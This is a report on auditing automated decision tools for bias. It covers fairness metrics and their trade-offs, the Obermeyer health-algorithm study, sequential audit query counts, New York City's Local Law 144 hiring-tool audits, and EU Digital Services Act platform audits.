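- The false negative rate is the share of people who would default that the tool passes as safe.
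- A calibrated tool's scores mean the same thing in every group. If 60% of the people marked high-risk in one group default, so do 60% of those marked high-risk in another.

The three can conflict when the groups have different base rates (the share of people who would default), even though each seems like something a fair tool should get right. In this invented example, 40% of group A and 20% of group B would default, and the lender refuses everyone the tool marks as high-risk.

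| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Refused | 60 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would default | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Accepted applicants who would default | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False negative rate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The tool is calibrated, since applicants marked high-risk have a 60% chance of default in both groups. But a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The lender accepts 40% of group A and 80% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.5.

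Suppose a different tool had group B's error rates in both groups. It would refuse 30 people in group A, of whom 24 (80%) would default, compared with 60% of those refused in group B, so it would not be calibrated. The impact ratio would rise to about 0.88.

Better engineering can reduce these conflicts but seldom removes them. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published proofs that no tool can have equal error rates and be calibrated in both groups unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. The question had come up over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, which could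 be true even if ProPublica was right.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained models on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. One model, trained to select men and women equally often, selected them at rates only 0.4 percentage points apart. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the share it correctly identified differed between the sexes by 32 percentage points.

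### Choosing a measure for hiring, credit and suspensions

The choice of measure depends on which kind of mistake hurts people and on whether anyone can find out which decisions were correct. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice in the report.

In hiring, the auditor should first calculate each group's selection rate for each job and each stage, because an employer almost never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. The employer can then check whether, among the people it hired, the tool's scores predict performance equally well for each group. This check leaves out everyone the tool rejected, and it will be biased if the performance ratings are biased.

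In credit, a lender's mistake harms applicants when it refuses people who would have repaid, so the auditor should compare false positive rates. The auditor should also check calibration, because if a tool underestimates one group's risk, some people in that group will get loans they can't repay. But lenders observe repayment only on the loans they make. They can partly fill this gap by using credit-bureau records of loans that refused applicants got elsewhere, or by accepting a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and tracking whether they repay. The second method gives better evidence but costs the lender money.

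For account suspensions, the most important figure is the share of innocent users who lose their accounts. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly suspends 50 of 10,000 honest drivers in one group and 150 of 10,000 in another. The groups keep their accounts at rates of 99.5% and 98.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.99, which is close to parity even though honest drivers in the second group are three times as likely to wrongly lose their income. When the harmful decision is rare, the auditor should compare how often each group is harmed.

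A platform has no automatic record of which users were innocent. Successful appeals undercount mistakes, because many people don't appeal and the people who review appeals may miss errors. The auditor can instead draw a random sample of suspended and active accounts and have trained reviewers examine each without knowing the user's group or what the tool decided. This would have been a better check on Uber's fraud decisions than the human review that the Dutch court found symbolic.

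### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a tool that US hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. The tool did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme with additional nurses and appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

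The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, but the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The tool therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

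An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have passed the tool. The researchers found the problem because they also had the patients' medical records and could compare the scores with another measure of need.

They told the developer, Optum, which found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. At a given score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company together changed the target to a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment on the company's data, so it is good evidence that the problem was fixable but doesn't show how quickly hospitals got a better version. Within days of publication, New York State regulators wrote to Optum's owner, UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the tool wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

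The same fault can occur wherever a company predicts something convenient to measure. A hiring tool trained on managers' ratings may predict whom managers like. If the letting company from the earlier sections trained its tool on court claims, the tool would partly predict which tenants landlords chose to sue. Before testing any error rate, an auditor should ask what outcome the tool predicts, who recorded that outcome, and whether the record is equally accurate for each group.

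### How many queries an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor often collects results one at a time and would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The ordinary z test isn't valid when used this way. If the groups don't actually differ, an auditor who repeats the test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of wrongly finding a difference, instead of 5%.

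Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested whether the gap between two groups exceeded a tolerance of five percentage points. After each query, their method compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above five points and the best explanation with a smaller gap. It reports a violation if the data favour the larger gap by at least 16 to 1, and compliance if they favour the smaller gap by at least 4.75 to 1. Otherwise the auditor continues until reaching 4,000 queries or running out of records.

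They tested the method on models that predicted income from two sets of census records, and repeated each audit 20 times. Each row of the table gives the average number of queries for two models. The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners that the model identified, or one minus the false negative rate.

| Gap between men and women | Yes-or-no decisions | Scores | Raw output before conversion to a score |
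|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points in selection rates | 191–215 | 94–114 | 75–77 |
| 9 points in selection rates | 2,349–2,412 | 2,157–2,406 | 691–708 |
| 1–2 points in true positive rates | 1,257–2,711 | 550–1,060 | Usually undecided |
| 8 points in true positive rates | Usually undecided | Usually undecided | Usually undecided |

An auditor who can see only decisions needs about 200 queries when the gap between groups is far above the tolerance, but more than ten times as many when it is four points above. Even then, 25–30% of the decision-only audits of the nine-point gap ended without an answer, as did 70–80% of those of the eight-point gap in true positive rates. The number of queries varied so much between runs that an auditor who planned for the average would often run out.

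Access to the raw output more than halved the queries needed to audit selection rates. The benefit was less consistent for true positive rates. Scores more than halved the queries needed for the smallest gaps, but audits of those gaps using raw output were usually inconclusive, and neither scores nor raw output consistently helped with the eight-point gap. The tests on scores and raw output compared group averages, and a gap in average scores is different from a gap in decisions. The stopping thresholds come from a simpler kind of test, so they don't guarantee a particular error rate here.

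In these decision-only audits, the method never cleared a model that exceeded the tolerance, though it wrongly rejected one compliant model in 10% of runs. "Undecided" is a legitimate result, but a company may be tempted to present it as a pass, so the auditor should report it clearly.

These queries were real people's records, with the correct answers attached. A campaign group testing an employer's website has no such records, and sending 2,400 invented applications would be expensive and easy to notice. Outsiders can realistically find large gaps in selection rates, but they will usually need the company's log to find small gaps or to measure error rates.

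### Finding out applicants' race or disability

The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask. The employer should make the question optional, explain why it is asking, and store the answers where recruiters and the tool can't see them. Rules in some sectors restrict asking. US lenders, for example, must collect information on race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans.

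Auditors who lack data on people's race sometimes estimate it. A common US method combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to give a probability for each group. Errors in these estimates can hide discrimination. Suppose the true selection rates for two groups of equal size are 0.5 and 0.4, and the method misclassifies 20% of each group as the other. The measured rates become 0.48 and 0.42, and the ratio between them rises from 0.8 to about 0.88. If the errors are related to the tool's decisions, the measured gap can also be too large. The auditor should test the method on some people whose race is known and report how often it was wrong.

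Differences in outcomes for disabled people are harder to measure, because auditors can't reliably infer disability from a name and address. Disability also covers very different conditions. A timed typing test may exclude someone with arthritis but not someone who is deaf, and a single ratio for all disabled applicants would average their results. Because there are few people in each category, the auditor will usually learn more by paying disabled testers to use the system with their own equipment, and by checking how the company handled requests for adjustments, than by comparing outcome rates.

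In the EU, ethnicity and health, which includes disability, are among the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Sex and age are not, so a company can more easily test for differences by sex or age. Until July 2026, the AI Act's permission to use special categories to find bias covered only developers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The act's *Article 4a*, which already applies, extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems, such as a car insurer's pricing model or a social network's moderation tool.

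The conditions are strict. The company must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards, and it must normally replace names with codes and record why no other data would do. For the newly covered companies, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for a limit of this kind, advising that such use be allowed only where the risk is sufficiently serious. The limit is awkward for a careful company, which may need the data to find out whether bias is likely. Complaints, published tests of similar tools or differences between neighbourhoods could supply the first evidence.

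The company must also keep the data from other parties, but Article 4a doesn't specify whether these include a hired audit firm. It is safer for the firm to write the test, watch the company run it and take away only the totals. The rule gives outside auditors no right to the data, and applicants may still decline to answer. The permission covers only AI systems, so it may not apply to a simple scorecard whose rules people wrote by hand.

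### What the numbers leave open

Equal selection rates do not show whether a hiring tool measures anything relevant to the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample, but it would be useless for hiring. The employer has to compare scores with later performance, or show that the test resembles the work, to establish a tool's relevance.

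The ratio for a tool also excludes what happens before and after the tool is used. If a hiring process has three stages and women's ratio is 0.9 at each, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it with a ratio of 0.73. Staff can introduce a gap after the tool makes its recommendations. If a tool recommends men and women at the same rate, and recruiters then interview 60% of the recommended men and 45% of the recommended women, the tool's ratio is 1, but the ratio for getting an interview is 0.75.

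A tool can treat groups differently even when their overall outcomes are equal. Ferrara describes how a model might favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two effects cancel out. He and his colleagues test for this by training a second model to predict a person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is reaching its decisions differently for different groups. Outcomes can also differ without unequal treatment, when the gap comes entirely from a qualification the job really requires.

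None of these measures shows why the tool rejected a particular person. In the first example, ten more women would have got an interview if their selection rate had matched the men's, but the log doesn't show which of the 60 rejected women those ten would have been. A woman who wants to know whether she was one of them needs the reasons for her own result.

An impact ratio alone can't establish whether a company broke the law. In a US disparate-impact claim, an employer can still try to justify a practice that produces a large gap. An employer with an impact ratio of exactly 1 may also have broken the law if a manager rejected even one applicant because she was a woman.

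## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants to have an independent auditor compare the outcomes by sex and race every year, and to publish a summary. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Because employers have to publish the results, outsiders can check the audits, which they can rarely do with the assessments and reviews that companies keep on file.

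### Which tools count

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. The law applies only if the employer does one of these things:

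- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way

If an employer's formula for ranking applicants gives 40% of the weight to the software's score and 30% each to an interview and a writing test, the employer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer covers its use of the software. An employer that gives the score and an interview 50% each also seems not to need an audit, since neither counts for more than the other.

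The computer must also have determined, at least in part, which inputs to use and how much each one matters, so the law doesn't cover a points table that a manager wrote by hand. It does cover early screening, even if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied for a specific job. The job usually has to be attached to an office in the city, though remote jobs can qualify. The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not the developer.

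### What the auditor must do

The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool can't audit it, nor can anyone who works for the employer or the developer or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or the developer can hire the auditor, so the law in effect requires a commissioned audit.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its ratio, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. The auditor leaves people of unknown sex or race out of the calculations and reports how many there are.

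The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that screens résumés. Women do almost as well as men, with a ratio of 0.98, and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84. But Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Only 17 of them applied, and if one more had succeeded, their ratio would have been 0.90.

The model audit also contains a mistake. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table by race and sex lists 395 Hispanic men and women, of whom it selected 172. The second table has 13 fewer applicants but 32 fewer selections, so leaving out applicants who didn't state their sex can't fully explain the difference. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 according to the first table and 0.84 according to the second.

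The data for an audit must normally come from real use of the tool. Several employers may pool their records, even if they aren't hiring for similar jobs, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city hasn't defined statistical significance or said what makes test data acceptable, but it forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex from other information, such as surnames.

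### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the careers section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, and the numbers, rates and ratios for each group. The employer must also state when it began using the tool and keep all this online until six months after it last uses the tool.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general statement on the careers page is enough, and once it has been there for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for any later vacancy. Applicants can also ask what kind of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it.

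Applicants can request another selection process, but the city's rules expressly do not require employers to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes making this request as a right to "opt out". An applicant with a disability may have a stronger claim to an alternative under other laws.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost about $547,000. Failing to give notice is a further violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear whether violations are also counted per tool, applicant or job posting.

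### No result is a failing result

An employer may keep using a tool regardless of its audit results. According to the city's official guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The second example audit in the rules, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That group had only 12 applicants, but an audit showing the same ratio for a much larger group would also satisfy the law.

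Discrimination law still applies to the tool. A different agency, the New York City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law, and the department refers discrimination complaints to it. Some early press coverage missed this division of responsibility. Gerchick and colleagues quote a 2023 news report saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

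The lack of a pass mark also gives employers a reason not to publish. An employer that posts a low ratio gives rejected applicants and federal regulators useful evidence. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine that is probably much smaller than the cost of a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise some clients to accept the fine.

### How rule-making narrowed the scope

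The 2021 law left "substantially assist" undefined. The department published draft rules in September 2022 and a second draft that December, and adopted the final version the following spring. Employers, developers, auditors and campaign groups commented on both drafts. In the second draft, the department revised its definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus". In the final version, it widened the definition of machine learning again, so not every change favoured employers.

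In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues analysed those comments and interviewed auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, the study found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits. The department is not solely to blame for these omissions, because the council's text had already limited the required tests to race, ethnicity and sex. The gap is still serious, since an audit under this law would not test for the age discrimination that applicants allege against Workday.

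The definition matters more than the list of groups because it lets each employer decide whether the law applies. Two employers that use the same model can have different duties if they describe their procedures differently. Someone who applied to both would benefit from an audit at only one, and couldn't tell why.

### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

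| | Employers searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers had put the audit in a website footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit below a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

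Nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without a visible audit broke the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer in this group might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have a finished audit that it prefers to keep private. The students didn't submit applications, so they would also have missed any notices that employers sent by email. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

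The sample isn't typical of the city's employers. It consists mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, along with large providers of internships. The researchers drew it from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they found in a pilot study. This would tend to make the share with audits too high.

Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues report evidence suggesting that employers hid bad results, though they can't prove it. Auditors told Groves's team that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

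### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, with six researchers spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

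| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group | 70% |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones | 28% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
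| Audits that didn't identify the job | 62% |

The 53% is much higher than nine low ratios out of 386 partly because the two studies counted different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if each had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. When the researchers treated each breakdown as one set of results, 41% of the sets with a low ratio showed a non-white group doing markedly worse than a white one. The rest had no clear pattern.

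The 70% is a worst case, and the 28% may be too low if applicants whose race or sex is unknown differ from the rest. Some audits lacked this data for well over half of applicants. Readers can infer very little from a ratio of 0.9 in such an audit.

About three-quarters of the reports used real data and 16% used test data. It was unclear which kind the remaining 9% used. At least one audit drew its test scores from a random-number generator. Random scores tend to produce ratios close to 1, whatever the tool's effect on real applicants. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

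When employers pool their records for an audit based on real data, the reader usually can't tell how many of the applicants applied to the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the developer HireVue, and some of the figures were identical. The four most likely shared an underlying analysis, which the rules may well allow. But an employer with a strict cut-off could be rejecting far more Black applicants than the others, and the pooled ratio might barely show it.

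An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had used a different group for comparison. In HackerRank's audits of its plagiarism detector, being selected was bad for the applicant, so a high ratio meant the opposite of what it means in other audits.

Companies still advertised their results. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

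Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which wants tougher rules for hiring tools. But the researchers published their data and code, so a sceptical employer can repeat the count.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had waited for complaints and received two in two years. One reason for the low number may be that 311, the city's information line, did not pass complaints on. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311 about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper.

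Complaining would have been difficult even if every call had gotten through, because the city asks complainants to name the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name.

The department had also reviewed what 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the Comptroller added that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. The regulator therefore also faces the problem of null compliance, which better training for the people who answer the phone won't solve.

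The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

Enforcement may now become stricter. Samuel Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine had said enforcing existing laws is central to the city's plans for AI. Even so, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026. It is unclear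 whether the department amended its hiring-tool rules during the year, so an employer should check the current text before commissioning an audit.

### What the law achieved and how to repair it

Before July 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. They now have more than a hundred audits, some covering the same tool in consecutive years. Even the criticism of Local Law 144 depends on what employers had to publish.

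Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That is a single example, and the human recruiters who took over, whose decisions don't have to be audited, may be more or less biased than the tools.

Most of the law's faults have a proposed remedy.

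| | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | An employer can avoid the law by giving the score less weight | Cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it (Wright and colleagues) |
| Drafting | No result has consequences | Set a minimum impact ratio (Wright and colleagues) |
| Drafting | The audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex | Add disability, age and pregnancy (Gerchick and colleagues) |
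| Audit method | Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Publish the range of possible ratios, and the results for applicants who gave no information (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Audit method | Pooled or invented data hide what one employer's tool does | Explain where the data came from, and measure results at the cut-offs employers use (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Audit method | Auditors struggle to get data from developers | Guarantee deeper access to the system (Gerchick and colleagues) |
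| Enforcement | The city doesn't know who uses these tools | Make employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Enforcement | Complaints go astray and reviews miss problems | Train staff, follow written procedures and see the tools demonstrated (the department's promises to the Comptroller) |

A minimum ratio is the most obvious remedy, but also the hardest to get right. A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, so banning every tool with such a ratio would punish some employers for bad luck. The city could require an explanation and a second, larger test before it prohibits a tool. A minimum would also give employers with poor results another reason to claim that the law doesn't apply to them, so the city should close that loophole first.

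Registration also depends on a wider definition, because if employers can still decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, a register will list only those that volunteer. Under a wider definition, an employer that used a scoring tool without registering would be breaking the law, and an inspector could establish that without seeing any statistics. A public register would also preserve old audits. Some employers and auditors now post each year's report at the same web address as the last one, which erases the earlier figures just as new ones become available for comparison.

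## Independent audits of large platforms under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and these cover much more than New York's audits do. The auditor must decide whether a platform complied with each of several dozen duties, such as telling users why it removed a post and protecting children. Platforms can also fail these audits, and most failed on at least one duty in each of the first two rounds.

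These rules apply to services used each month by at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and, according to Peers, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. A service's first audit report is due a year after the rules begin to apply to it, so ChatGPT's is unlikely before late 2027.

### The yearly cycle

The European Commission explains the cycle in guidance on the reports. It has six steps:

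1. The platform assesses its systemic risks under Article 34. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The platform must consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It also needs an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.
2. It adopts measures against those risks under Article 35. It might change how it ranks posts, for example, or check users' ages.
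3. It hires an auditor under Article 37 and gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.
4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and recommends changes wherever the conclusion isn't fully positive.
5. Within a month, the platform answers in an audit implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to comply.
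6. The platform sends all these reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It may black out confidential passages if it justifies each one to the regulators.

The public can read both a large platform's risk assessment and an independent auditor's opinion of it. The GDPR and the AI Act do not require private companies to publish either. The dates are worth comparing, because a platform must publish its latest risk assessment even if the auditor examined an earlier period.

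### What an opinion means

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions or explains why it can't.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |
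| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor gives no conclusion |

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that broke one duty out of 75 gets the same overall opinion as one that broke 40, so readers can learn much more from the separate conclusions.

The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. Accountants also offer "limited assurance", based on less evidence, but that isn't enough here. The auditor's confidence is only as useful as the benchmark it applies, which the platform often sets. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, and Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook defines "timely" as within 72 hours. An auditor can be very confident that Facebook met this deadline without assessing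 whether 72 hours is soon enough.

Article 37 also requires the auditor to be independent. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have expertise in risk management and the technical skill to audit algorithms.

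These conditions limit what other business an auditor can do with a platform and how long the two can work together. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can hire a different firm the following year.

### The results of the first three rounds

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024. Albert writes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of them. According to the magazine Compact, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion.

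KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round of audits with the next. KPMG audits platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
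| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% probably overstates the improvement. The percentages exclude duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion, so a platform's record looks better if a negative conclusion one year becomes a disclaimer the next, as happened at X. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025, and four of the 23 were new to the audits.

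A service's results can also change for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Auditors were most hesitant about risk management. In 2024, only X received negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, while four services under investigation by the Commission (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received disclaimers. The other services received positive conclusions, often with comments. Albert found that these comments were mostly vague and procedural, although recommendations must address specific issues and explain their impact, according to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. At least three auditors advised platforms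 to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment, but none of them told its client that a particular feature should have had one.

In 2025 the conclusions on risk management were as follows.

| | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Considering what influences the risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
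| Reducing the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

KPMG concludes that platforms' risk procedures have matured. Two democracy groups, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the platforms' first two rounds of published risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they deal with threats to elections and public debate (EPD, *The Digital Services Act*). A third group reviewed the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and judged them unlikely to make platforms accountable (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026). KPMG wants audits to look useful and campaigners want stricter enforcement, but both accounts may be right, because a platform can document its decisions better without improving them.

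The third round began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that some reports were still missing on 1 December, so any count of this year's opinions would be incomplete. It also found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write.

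Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

The 2026 reports also show that a risk assessment can cover a subject but overlook an important part of the risk. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images of real people that its chatbot, Grok, may have generated without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only whether X had considered AI-generated images would find nothing wrong.

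### How X replaced its auditor

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, which finished its report on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Eight months earlier, the Commission had opened a formal investigation of X that covered risk management, among other matters. FTI still gave conclusions on X's risk management duties, and those on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) were negative.

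One of FTI's reasons, according to Albert, was that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately, but never produced the assessment. FTI also criticised X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks.

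X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. It argued that the law was unclear, that the investigation was still under way and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

For the next audit X hired BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 provisions.

| BDO's treatment | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Positive, or positive with comments | 51 |
| Checked only the design of X's procedures, because no relevant event had occurred | 14 |
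| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

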